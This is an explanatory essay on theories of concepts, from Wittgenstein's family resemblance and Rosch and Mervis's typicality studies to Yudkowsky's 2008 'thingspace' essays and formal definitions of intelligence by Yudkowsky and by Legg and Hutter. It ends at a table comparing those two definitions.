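# Yudkowsky's "Cluster Structure of Thingspace" and the Definition of Intelligence and AGI

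## How philosophers and psychologists came to doubt strict definitions, 1953 to 1991

The classical theory of concepts holds that a word such as "bird" or "bachelor" is defined by a list of properties that every member of the category has and no non-member has in full. Philosophers call these properties necessary and sufficient conditions, since a thing must have each of them to belong to the category and having all of them is enough. The theory goes back to Plato. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, date the first serious challenges to it to the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology. Those challenges led to the psychology of categories that Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on for his 2008 essays on words as clusters.

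The stock example of a strict definition is that of "bachelor." Every bachelor is an unmarried adult man, and every unmarried adult man is a bachelor. The description "unmarried adult man" is the word's intension. Its extension is the set of all actual bachelors, which changes when a bachelor marries, even though the intension stays the same.

The classical theory lasted because it used a concept's components to explain so much. It held that a child learns a concept by putting its components together and applies it by checking that each one is present. It also used those components to explain why "Smith is a bachelor" guarantees that Smith is a man. But as Laurence and Margolis point out, nobody has found definitions for most concepts.

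### Wittgenstein on games

In sections 65 to 71 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a critic who complains that he has discussed language at length without saying what all language has in common. He replies that there may be no such common feature, and argues this using the word "game". He asks the reader to look at actual games instead of assuming that they must share something. Not all games involve competition, since patience is a card game for one player. Not all have a winner or loser, since a child can play by throwing a ball against a wall and catching it. Skill matters in chess but hardly at all in games of pure luck.

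Games resemble one another in overlapping ways. Board games share some features with card games, and card games share others with ball games, but features disappear and reappear from one kind of game to the next. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance, because build, eye colour and gait recur among relatives although no one trait runs through the whole family. He compared it to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres and not from one fibre running its whole length. He allowed that a speaker can draw a sharp boundary around "game" for a special purpose, but argued that nobody needs one to use the word. People can teach the word by giving examples, just as they can usefully tell someone to "stand roughly there" without marking an exact spot.

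Wittgenstein's argument offers plausible definitions of "game" and a counterexample to each, so it shows only that those definitions fail. A cleverer one might succeed. Bernard Suits made a well-known attempt in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as, in brief, a voluntary effort to overcome unnecessary obstacles. But even if Suits was right, people had used "game" competently for centuries without his definition, so Wittgenstein's point that people can use a word without being able to define it still holds. A more serious gap in the argument is that resemblance alone does not explain where the family of games ends, since any two things resemble each other in some respect.

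Later failures to define words made the pessimism about definitions look more justified. Laurence and Margolis retell the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attempt to define "to paint", an ordinary verb, with the noun "paint" available for use in the definition. Covering a surface with paint is not enough, because a paint factory that explodes and covers bystanders in paint has not painted them. Requiring an agent does not help, because someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers their new shoes has not painted the shoes. Requiring an intention does not help either, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling.

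### Rosch and Mervis measure family resemblance

Wittgenstein offered no data for his idea, but Rosch and Mervis (1975) collected some in *Family Resemblances*. They restated the idea as a pattern of items AB, BC, CD, DE, in which each item shares an element with a neighbour but no element is common to all of them. They then tested whether this pattern explains typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge a thing to be. For example, people judge a chair to be a more typical piece of furniture than a radio.

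They took six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and chose 20 items in each, from excellent examples to poor ones. Each of 400 psychology students received one item from each category and had 90 seconds per item to list its attributes, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false. If an attribute listed for one item was plainly true of another in the same category, the judges credited it to that item too, but they could not add attributes of their own.

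Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute from 1 to 20, according to how many items in the category had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. For example, a category they invented for a later experiment has six letter strings: JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. No letter occurs in all six, but M occurs in five, H in four, P in three, X in two and J in one, so JXPHM scores 15. PHMQB scores 21 because its letters are shared by more of the strings.

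For the natural categories, Rosch and Mervis ranked the items by this score and compared the ranking with typicality ratings from other people on a seven-point scale. They also counted how many attributes the five most typical items had in common, and did the same for the five least typical.

| Category | Correlation of score with typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
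|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

These correlations are very high, and they barely changed when the researchers replaced the weights with their logarithms. Almost nothing was true of all 20 items in a category. Four categories had a single universal attribute and two had none, and three of those four attributes were also true of many things outside the category ("you eat it", for fruit). The last two columns suggest why people still feel sure there is a common element. Someone who hears "vehicle" thinks of cars, trucks and buses, which have a great deal in common, and forgets sleds and elevators. Rosch and Mervis called this an illusion of common elements and thought it might be why definitions seem so reasonable.

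Typical members also had less in common with neighbouring categories. When students listed the attributes of pictured chairs and cars, the more typical chairs shared fewer attributes with sofas, stools and cushions (the correlation between typicality and shared attributes was −0.67), and the more typical cars shared fewer with trucks, buses and motorcycles (−0.86). Rosch and Mervis connected both results to cue validity, which is how often a feature occurs with a category divided by how often it occurs across all the relevant categories. Typical members have many features that are good cues to their category. Feathers are a good cue to birds because many birds have them and little else does.

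In natural categories the experimenters could only observe that overlap and typicality go together, but with the invented letter strings they could control the overlap. Students learned to sort the strings, with the letters of each in scrambled order. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the central strings and 5.5 on the outermost, and after practice they recognised the central ones faster (560 milliseconds against 692). They also ranked the central strings as better examples. So overlap can produce typicality, at least in a laboratory task with six members per category.

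Rosch and Mervis concluded that formal criteria are "neither a logical nor psychological necessity". Their data support the psychological claim better than the logical one. The students had ninety seconds to write down what came to mind, and a definition of furniture might be too abstract to come to mind. Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent defining attributes. But their results make it hard to believe that ordinary speakers have a list of such attributes ready and consult it.

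### Reasoning from robins and geese

Rips (1975), in *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, showed that typicality affects inference as well as ratings. In three experiments with 404 undergraduates, he told the students that every member of one species had an unknown disease and asked them to estimate what proportion of each of several other species had it too. Heit (2000), in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, gives examples of the results. Students generalised more readily from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears, which are less like rabbits. They also generalised more readily from a bluejay, a typical bird, than from a goose.

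People had rated how similar the species were to one another and to the category name, and Rips turned the ratings into distances on a two-dimensional map. Hampton and Cannon (2004) explain in *Category-based induction* that this gave him three possible predictors: the distance from the diseased species to the other species, the distance from the diseased species to the category name, and the distance from the other species to the category name. Only the two distances involving the diseased species mattered. The distance between a typical and an atypical species is the same in both directions, but the inference is weaker when it starts from the atypical one, so people expected a disease in a typical bird to turn up in an atypical one more than the reverse.

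Rips explained this by supposing that people assume an unfamiliar property is distributed like the properties they know. A typical species shares more of its known traits with other members of the category, so its new trait should be shared more widely too. This reasoning is sensible for inferences about the whole category, but it does not obviously justify the asymmetry between two particular species. If bluejays and geese have about equally many traits, the traits they share make up about the same fraction of each species' traits, and the inference should be about equally good in both directions.

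The asymmetry has held up less well than the other findings. Daniel Osherson and colleagues (1990) asked people to choose between arguing from bats to mice and arguing from mice to bats, and the answers split evenly. According to Hampton and Cannon, a reliable asymmetry appeared only when the instructions said that one argument in each pair must be better. Hampton and Cannon also found, as Rips had not, that people were more willing to extend a property to a typical target. They used 22 sets, each with one starting species and two target species that were equally similar to it, one typical and one not. In their regression, similarity between the two species had about three times the weight of the target's typicality (0.73 against 0.25). If an inference is strengthened by the typicality of both the starting species and the target, the asymmetry can shrink or vanish. The evidence for the role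 of similarity is much stronger, and Heit reports the effect in studies of children as young as four.

### Odd numbers, grandmothers and bookends

By the early 1980s, many psychologists believed that if people rated some members of a category as better examples than others, the category had no definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this belief on categories that certainly have definitions. They used odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures, alongside sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. People gave graded ratings for every category. They rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and a mother as a better example of a female than a princess. They also confirmed more quickly that the "better" members belonged. In a last experiment, the researchers first asked new participants whether membership was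 a matter of degree. The participants said that being an odd number was all or nothing, but still gave graded ratings.

So people can grade the members of a category that has an exact definition, and graded ratings are therefore not evidence that a category lacks one. Armstrong and colleagues sketched a dual theory to explain this, in which a concept may have a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for recognising members quickly. The concept "grandmother" fits this theory well. Hampton (1998) observes in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* that a woman is a grandmother if and only if she is the mother of a parent, while white hair, a rocking chair and home-baked cookies make her a typical one.

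The objection defeats one inference, but it does not supply a definition of furniture or undermine Rosch and Mervis's finding that people can name almost nothing common to all furniture. People can name what odd numbers have in common, since each leaves a remainder of one when divided by two. There is also evidence about membership itself, the subject of the dispute. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had thirty students decide, yes or no, whether each of 540 things belonged to a given category, and then do it again in another session. The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. They disagreed with one another about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their minds between sessions. A hidden core definition of furniture could still exist, but it does not settle these intermediate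 cases for the people who supposedly have it.

### Why similarity is not enough

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin raised a different objection in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). They doubted that similarity explains anything until someone has said which features count. Plums and lawnmowers share endlessly many properties, since both weigh less than 1,000 kilograms, less than 1,001, and so on. Counting shared attributes can therefore make any two things as similar as one likes. Wittgenstein's argument had the same gap, and Rosch and Mervis had not closed it, because they let their participants decide which attributes to list.

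Murphy and Medin answered that people's theories about the world hold a category together. If a guest jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, we may think he is drunk because drunkenness explains the behaviour, even though nobody would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunks. Hampton compares this kind of judgement to a doctor's diagnosis, where the doctor looks for the condition that best accounts for the symptoms. On this view, people often see things as similar because they belong to the same category, rather than the other way round.

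Lance Rips, who had run the island studies, looked for cases in which people judge an object more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. In work he published in 1989, he told people about a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals had turned into something insect-like. They judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. He also asked about a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza a person could imagine. Over a range of such pairs, people put the object in the category that varies in size (here, the pizza) in 63% of judgments, but rated it more similar to the category with a fixed size (the quarter) in 69%.

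Defenders of prototypes, the ideal or average members to which people may compare new cases, have replies to this. Hampton points out that each category can have its own threshold for similarity, and that people may simply set a high one for quarters and a low one for pizzas. The chemical accident is harder to explain this way, but a prototype can include parentage and internal structure as well as surface appearance, just as some of Rosch and Mervis's attributes included function. People also don't reliably defer to deeper facts. When Hampton told participants about the offspring of two zebras which, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse, only a third said that it was really a zebra. I think defenders can therefore keep similarity as a description of how people do much of their everyday sorting, but they have to concede the main point, because something other than similarity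 must determine which attributes go into the prototype and how much weight each one gets.

### Categories as a means of prediction

Neither side had said much about what categories are for, though Rosch had proposed that a system of categories should give the most information for the least mental effort. John Anderson built a mathematical model on a similar idea in *The Adaptive Nature of Human Categorization* (1991). His approach, which he called rational analysis, was to work out what problem the mind has to solve, find the best solution given how the world is, and see whether people behave that way. Anderson took the problem to be prediction. People see some features of a thing and need to guess others, such as whether it bites, and sorting things into categories helps them guess well.

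In place of a prototype, Anderson gave each category a set of probabilities, one for every feature a member might have. To predict an unseen feature *j* from the observed features *F*, the model takes a weighted average over the categories *k*:

P(*j* | *F*) = Σₖ P(*k* | *F*) × P(*j* | *k*)

Suppose someone glimpses a small flying animal at dusk and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it is a bird and a 0.1 chance that it is a bat. If 80% of birds in the area build nests and no bats do, the chance that this animal builds a nest is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The calculation doesn't require a feature that every bird has.

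The model uses the same calculation to form its categories. For each object in turn, it calculates the probability that the object belongs to each existing category, given the category's size and its members' features, and the probability that it belongs to a new one. It then assigns the object to the most probable category. A name such as "bird" is just another feature to predict, like wings or nests.

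This explains much of what Rosch and Mervis had found, since a typical member is one whose features are probable given its category. It addresses less of Murphy and Medin's argument, because the modeller chooses the features before the calculation starts and the model treats them as independent within a category. The model can represent that most birds have wings and that most birds fly, but it doesn't link the wings to the flying.

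## Yudkowsky's 2008 essays on words as clusters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who later founded the discussion site LessWrong, published "A Human's Guide to Words" on the blog Overcoming Bias in February and March 2008. He wanted to explain why people argue over definitions and how they can stop. Like Anderson, he treated a category as a way to guess a thing's unseen features from those already seen.

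### Objects as points in a space

Three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light, can describe any colour on a screen, so each colour is a point in a three-dimensional space. We can then measure how much closer blue is to blue-green than to red, which is otherwise hard to say. If blue is (0, 0, 5), blue-green is (0, 3, 2) and red is (5, 0, 0), then blue is about 4.2 units from blue-green and 7.1 from red.

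In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Yudkowsky extends this idea from colours to objects. Thingspace has a dimension for every property an object can have, such as mass or volume, and each object is a single point in it. A 70-gram robin has the coordinate 70 on the mass dimension. Its DNA can be represented too, with one coordinate for each of its millions of bases.

Someone who is unsure of a robin's mass and volume can picture a cloud instead of a point, thickest where the robin most probably is. If they know its density well but not its size, the cloud stretches along a sloping line, because mass is density times volume and a heavier robin would have to be bigger.

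Suppose someone plots every bird in the world. Robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons form tight groups close to each other, eagles and falcons form another group nearby, and penguins, chickens and ostriches lie further out. These points are the extension of "bird". Yudkowsky pictures the intension as a glow laid over them, bright around the robins and dim around the penguins.

Yudkowsky argues that the cluster existed in the world first, that people formed the concept by observing it, and that such a cluster may have no necessary and sufficient conditions for membership. But he spaces the birds on his map by how similar they seem to people, so the map already involves human judgement. He still needs an account of distance that doesn't rely on human concepts, though this doesn't refute his claim that the cluster came first.

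On this view, a definition is a hint for finding a cluster. In *Similarity Clusters*, Yudkowsky retells the story that Plato's Academy defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes the Cynic responded with a plucked chicken. Someone who doesn't know the word "human" can still use the definition to find a few humans, notice that they also talk and make tools, and see that the chicken is nothing like them. The argument covers only clusters that people find by observation, not exact mathematical definitions such as that of an odd number.

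### The factory with two bins

In *Disguised Queries*, the reader imagines a job sorting objects from a conveyor belt. Susan, the senior sorter, explains that blue eggs are "bleggs", red cubes are "rubes", and each kind has its own bin. Bleggs are also furred, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. When a purple egg arrives, the reader hesitates, because bleggs are supposed to be blue. But the egg is furred and flexible like other bleggs, so Susan treats it as a blegg with a colour defect.

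The worker then learns that bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, both of which are useful to industry. Susan adds that only 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. Vanadium is found in 95% of purple bleggs and 92% of hard ones. These exceptions count against defining "blegg" as "object containing vanadium" and treating colour and fur only as clues.

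If the factory's scanner finds palladium in an otherwise ordinary blegg, the worker should put it in the rube bin, because the bins are for separating the metals. But the worker should still expect the object to glow faintly in the dark. Nearly all bleggs glow and almost no rubes do, and blue eggs with palladium glow as often as blue eggs with vanadium.

So the worker can't answer "Is it a blegg?" without knowing what the answer is for. Yudkowsky calls this a disguised query, because the question stands in for another one, here either "Which bin?" or "Will it glow?" He says the same of the argument over whether atheism is a religion. He suggests that people who insist on calling it one really want to argue that atheists reason no better than believers, or that atheism is as likely to cause violence. This is a guess about their motives, but if he is right, they can't settle the matter with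 a dictionary, because changing a definition doesn't change how atheists think or behave.

### Why a question seems to remain

Once the worker knows an object's colour, shape, texture, metal and glow, nothing is left to predict. Yet people may still feel they haven't found out whether it is really a blegg. Yudkowsky explains this feeling by comparing two designs for a neural network, a set of linked units that pass signals to one another.

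The first design in *Neural Categories* has a unit for each feature and links every unit to every other. With *N* features it needs *N*(*N* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five features and 4,950 for a hundred. A link grows stronger when its two features occur together, so after training on many bleggs, an egg shape and fur activate the units for vanadium and glowing. No unit stands for "blegg". The network can be slow to settle, and it can count the same evidence twice, because the glow unit raises the activation of the vanadium unit, which then raises the activation of the glow unit.

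The second design links each feature only to a central unit that stands for the category, so it needs one link per feature. The observed features activate the central unit, which then activates the unobserved ones, in one pass. This design handles exceptions badly. If red objects never glow, even when they resemble bleggs in every other way, the fully linked network can store that fact in the link between colour and glow, but the central-unit network has no such link. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is probably closer to the central-unit design anyway, because it is fast and uses few resources, and real animals are rarely halfway between a cat and a dog.

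In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, he uses this difference to explain the leftover question. Every unit in the fully linked network stands for something testable, so doing all the tests settles every unit. The other network also has a central unit, which is still unsettled after those tests. Someone whose brain works like this second network can know Pluto's orbit, shape and mass and still wonder whether it is a planet. They don't notice that the feeling comes from how their brain sorts things, so the question seems to be about Pluto.

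Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support this explanation, and he admits that neither network is biologically realistic. The explanation also needs correcting, because if the strengths of the links are fixed, the observed features determine the activity of the central unit too. How strong each link should be can still be undecided. Yudkowsky comes close to this when he describes the Pluto argument as one about how to wire up the central unit. The explanation does fit McCloskey and Glucksberg's finding that students changed their minds about whether bookends are furniture, since the students presumably knew what bookends were like all along.

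### A worked example

An example shows what the central unit does. Suppose bleggs and rubes are equally common, and that egg shape and fur each have a probability of 0.95 among bleggs and 0.05 among rubes. A purple, furred egg comes down the belt. Purple is equally common in both clusters, so the worker can ignore the colour.

The probability of finding both an egg shape and fur is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 for a blegg and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for a rube. The probability that this object is a blegg is therefore

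0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 361/362, or about 0.997.

Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the category is known, shape doesn't help predict fur. Across all the objects, shape and fur are strongly correlated. Half of all objects have fur, but 90.5% of egg-shaped objects do, because most of them are bleggs. Among bleggs alone, the probability of fur is 0.95 whatever the shape.

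Yudkowsky's own example in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* is the category "human". If you learn that an unknown thing speaks Chinese, you should think it more likely to wear clothes. But once you know that Fred is human, learning that he has lost a finger doesn't make him more likely to be a nudist. Statisticians call the method that assumes this independence naive Bayes, because the assumption is rarely quite true. Yudkowsky points out that the central-unit network can do the same calculation. In the numerical example, each feature is 19 times as probable in one cluster as in the other, so each adds the logarithm of 19 to the central unit's total, and an S-shaped response curve converts the total into 361/362.

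The factory's figures contradict the assumption that knowing an object is a blegg tells the worker everything relevant about its metal. Ordinary bleggs contain vanadium 98% of the time, compared with 95% for purple bleggs and 92% for hard ones. A worker who remembers only the word "blegg" therefore loses some information, though not much.

### Doing without the word

If a word hides the real question, people can try to do without it. In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky borrows a rule from the party game Taboo, in which a player must get a partner to guess a word, such as "baseball", without saying it or other obvious words like "bat" and "hit".

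He applies the rule to the old puzzle of whether a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says it does, and Barry says it doesn't. When neither may say "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate, and Barry says that nobody hears anything. They agree on both points, so their dispute was only about the word. But if Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to survive, they still disagree when neither may say "human". The rule can also expose false agreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years, but that many would expect different things if they had to describe it without using that term.

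Yudkowsky tells people to describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms" instead of swapping in a synonym. In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, he recommends picturing the thing as if for the first time, so that a baseball bat becomes a long, tapering wooden rod.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a very similar test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. To test for this, the parties stop using the word and check whether they still disagree about any part of the original dispute. For example, two people might disagree about whether free will is possible if earlier events determine everything we do. Without the phrase "free will", they may still disagree about whether people would be morally responsible in such a world, in which case their dispute isn't only about the word. If they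 agree about responsibility and everything else relevant, their dispute was probably verbal.

When the dispute has the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own label. One person can use "freedom₁" for the ability to do what one wants, and the other "freedom₂" for the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They can then ask which ability matters for responsibility without arguing over which one is really freedom.

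Chalmers allows for an exception that Yudkowsky's essay lacks. Two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. If they give up "conscious" and its synonyms, they can no longer state their disagreement. Yudkowsky's rule would suggest that they have nothing left to disagree about. Chalmers thinks they may still disagree but lack the words to say so, because some concepts are too basic to explain in simpler terms. He suggests that "ought" and "exist" may also express such concepts. He admits that he has no conclusive argument for these bedrock concepts, and he thinks people can rarely appeal to them. But if they exist, failing to restate a dispute without the disputed word is good evidence that the dispute is merely verbal when the word is one like "planet" or "car", but not when it expresses a bedrock concept.

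### Which properties count

The distance between two objects in thingspace depends on which properties one counts and how heavily one weights each. Murphy and Medin had used this point to criticise prototypes, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman had made it earlier, in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). Goodman observed that at an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers care about who owns it and where it is going.

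Even the choice of units can change which of two things is closer to a third. Suppose one bird differs from a second only by 2 kilograms in mass, and from a third only by 1 metre in wingspan. In kilograms and metres, the first bird is closer to the third. In kilograms and centimetres, it is closer to the second, because the difference in wingspan is now 100. Yudkowsky mentioned a standard fix, rescaling every dimension to a standard deviation of 1. A commenter on LessWrong's rerun of *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* replied that one could just as well give every dimension the same range, and that both choices are arbitrary.

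Satosi Watanabe had turned the general objection into a theorem in the 1960s. Take two swans, A and B, and an ugly duckling, C. Suppose that belonging to any group of these birds counts as a property, even an odd one such as "is A or C". The two swans then share two properties, belonging to {A, B} and to {A, B, C}. But swan A and the duckling also share two, belonging to {A, C} and to {A, B, C}. For any number of objects, if every grouping counts equally, every pair is equally similar. The birds can form clusters only if some properties count for more than others.

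In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, Yudkowsky imagines a word, "wiggin", for people with green eyes and black hair. The word is useful only if the two traits occur together more often than chance would predict, or if people with both traits tend to share something else, such as a taste for ketchup. Suppose 10% of people have green eyes and 20% have black hair. If the traits were independent, 2% would have both. If 6% have both, learning that someone has green eyes raises the probability that they have black hair from 20% to 60%. Mutual information measures how much we learn about one property from knowing another, and it doesn't depend on the units used, such as metres or centimetres.

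That solves the problem of units but doesn't settle which properties to count. In Murphy and Medin's example, weighing less than 1,000 kilograms is an excellent predictor of weighing less than 1,001, but nobody needs a word for things with both properties.

Yudkowsky also argued, in *Where to Draw the Boundary?*, that categorising is a kind of guessing, so a definition can be mistaken. Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, developed this idea in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), which disputes the claim that a list of "fish" containing salmon, sharks and dolphins can't be wrong because it is only a list. Sailors had a reason to group these animals, since they all have fins and swim. But in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Davis argues that as people learned more about animals, thingspace gained dimensions, and on many of them dolphins belong with monkeys and horses.

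Davis accepts that people's values affect which features they want to predict. In the discussion of his essay *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), he says that dolphins can cluster with fish on some dimensions and with mammals on others, without contradiction. He claims that once someone has chosen what to predict, the data determine where the boundary should go. He also prefers clusters that show up on many dimensions. For example, a fake promotion to "Vice President of Sorting" changes a person's business card, but the card then predicts nothing else about them.

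John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, replied to Davis that starting from a chosen set of dimensions is backwards, because the world doesn't come with a list of properties and finding the right ones is most of the task. Wentworth looks for them using conditional independence between objects. Someone who knows nothing about trees can learn about the next tree by examining one, but someone who already knows all the general facts about trees can't. The word "tree" points to those general facts. A learner could start with raw data such as camera pixels, look for summaries that make different parts of the data independent of one another, and then repeat the process on the summaries.

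Wentworth and David Lorell later called a summary of this kind a natural latent if the parts of the data are independent of one another given the summary, and if the summary can still be worked out when any one part is missing. In the worked example, the blegg category meets the first condition exactly but the second only roughly, because a worker who can't see the fur is 95% sure of the category instead of 99.7%. With ten such features, losing one would hardly matter. In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two observers make the same predictions about the same data and both use natural latents, each can work out the other's latent from their own.

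This is a much better answer to Goodman than rescaling, because it derives the important features from the data. But it still assumes that both observers start with the same data, divided into the same parts, and a strange enough division would bring Watanabe's problem back. Humans seem to start with some built-in preferences. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues note in *REFRESH* (2021) that how easily people learn a category depends on how its members line up with particular dimensions. That helps explain why people agree about clusters, though they could agree on poor dimensions.

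### How original the essays are

Critics have complained that the essays only repackage older philosophy, but Yudkowsky did credit predecessors. In the notes to *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity*, he cites Rosch, Rips and the linguist George Lakoff, along with Jerrold Sadock's work on approximation and Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati's on similarity. In *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, Reason (2021) adds that Yudkowsky openly draws on the pragmatist philosophers Charles Peirce and William James, and on Alfred Korzybski and S. I. Hayakawa, who warned against confusing words with the things they stand for.

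Reason, who is sympathetic to LessWrong, quotes several of the critics, one of whom called Yudkowsky's writings "poorly necromanced mid 20th century analytic philosophy". Wittgenstein's family resemblance is the obvious precedent, but others are closer. Philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) described concepts as regions of a geometric space in which distance represents dissimilarity. Anderson's 1991 model treated features as independent within a category, as naive Bayes does.

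In 2020 Reason offered bounties for clear precedents in mainstream philosophy, but found the question too large to settle. Reason argues in Yudkowsky's defence that many philosophers kept searching for exact definitions long after Wittgenstein and the pragmatists, whereas Yudkowsky gave people practical techniques for avoiding the problem. Reason also points out that Chalmers published a nearly identical version of the taboo method several years after Yudkowsky.

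But that doesn't show that Yudkowsky thought of it first. Chalmers mentions in a note that he had applied the method in a 2005 conference talk, "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism". He doesn't cite Yudkowsky, so the two may well have arrived at it independently. LessWrong's wiki entry, *Rationalist Taboo*, says that philosophers have a parallel procedure called "unpacking". Yudkowsky's explanation of why a question seems to remain when every feature is known is more likely to be new. None of the critics Reason quotes names an earlier source for it.

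## Defining "intelligence" and "agent", 2008 to 2026

Yudkowsky argued in early 2008 that most words name clusters and have no exact definition. That October he nevertheless defined "intelligence" and called his definition the necessary and sufficient meaning of the word. He based it on a measure of how well someone or something steers the world towards a goal.

### Optimization power

The measure in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) needs two things. One is a ranking of the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. The other is a way to say how large any set of outcomes is, which for a finite list can simply be a count. We find the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and take its negative base-2 logarithm:

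optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a machine has ten on-off switches and works best with all of them on. There are 1,024 possible settings, so turning on all ten achieves a 1-in-1,024 outcome, which counts as 10 bits. If four settings were equally good, choosing any one of them would count as 8 bits. The number of bits measures how unlikely a success is, not how much it matters. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch decides whether the world survives, and setting it correctly counts as one bit.

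The ten bits depend on an assumption that every setting is equally likely if nobody intervenes. If each switch would be on nine times out of ten anyway, all ten would be on 35% of the time, and turning them all on would count as only 1.5 bits. Someone who recorded only how many switches were on would count eleven outcomes, from zero to ten, and the same success would count as 3.5 bits. A later LessWrong post, *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that nobody had said exactly what a "random try" was. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the assumption explicit by starting from a default distribution, which can represent what we expect if the agent does nothing, but someone still has to choose that distribution. Goodman had found the same problem with similarity, which also depends on how one describes things.

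We also need to know what the agent prefers. If thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, anyone can claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that a claim about goals must help us predict what happens next, and must do so better than a simpler description. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it "wants" to land heads doesn't help us predict the next flip any better than saying that it always does.

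He also treats a high score as strong evidence of an optimizer, which a commenter showed to be a mistake. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The evidence depends on how probable the result is with an optimizer compared with without one.

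### Efficiency and breadth

Another commenter objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A day later, Yudkowsky answered by defining intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. Efficiency means the bits of optimization achieved relative to the resources used. Natural selection produced the bee and the beaver, but through millions of real trials, and Yudkowsky rates its intelligence as zero.

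A definition of intelligence that requires breadth excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov could have defeated it by kicking it off the table, which it could not have foreseen or prevented. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, but did not say how to weigh time against energy or computing power. Plain division could also rank a timer that flips one switch above a chess champion, because the timer uses so little energy that it might achieve more bits per joule. His requirement that intelligence be broad excludes the timer, but he gave no rule for combining scores from different domains.

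Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, had already proposed such a rule. Legg had collected 71 definitions of intelligence, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts". He thought better of some from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own, by which an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned that idea into a formula:

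Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action based on the history so far. Each environment μ responds to an action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

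Suppose a simple environment takes 3 bits to describe and a chess-like one takes 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets full marks at the chess-like game and nothing in the simple environment scores about 0.001. A mediocre learner that gets half marks in the simple environment and nothing at the game scores 0.0625, which is 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and rank Deep Blue below a crude program that records which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. They admit they don't know how well a human would score.

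| | Yudkowsky | Legg and Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A ranking of outcomes, known or inferred | A reward from the environment |
| Success | Improbability of doing as well by chance, in bits | Expected total reward, from 0 to 1 |
| Breadth | Many domains, with no rule for combining them | All computable environments, with more weight on simple ones |
| Cost | Divided into the score | Left out |
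| Left to choice | Default probabilities, domains and resources | The machine that runs the programs |

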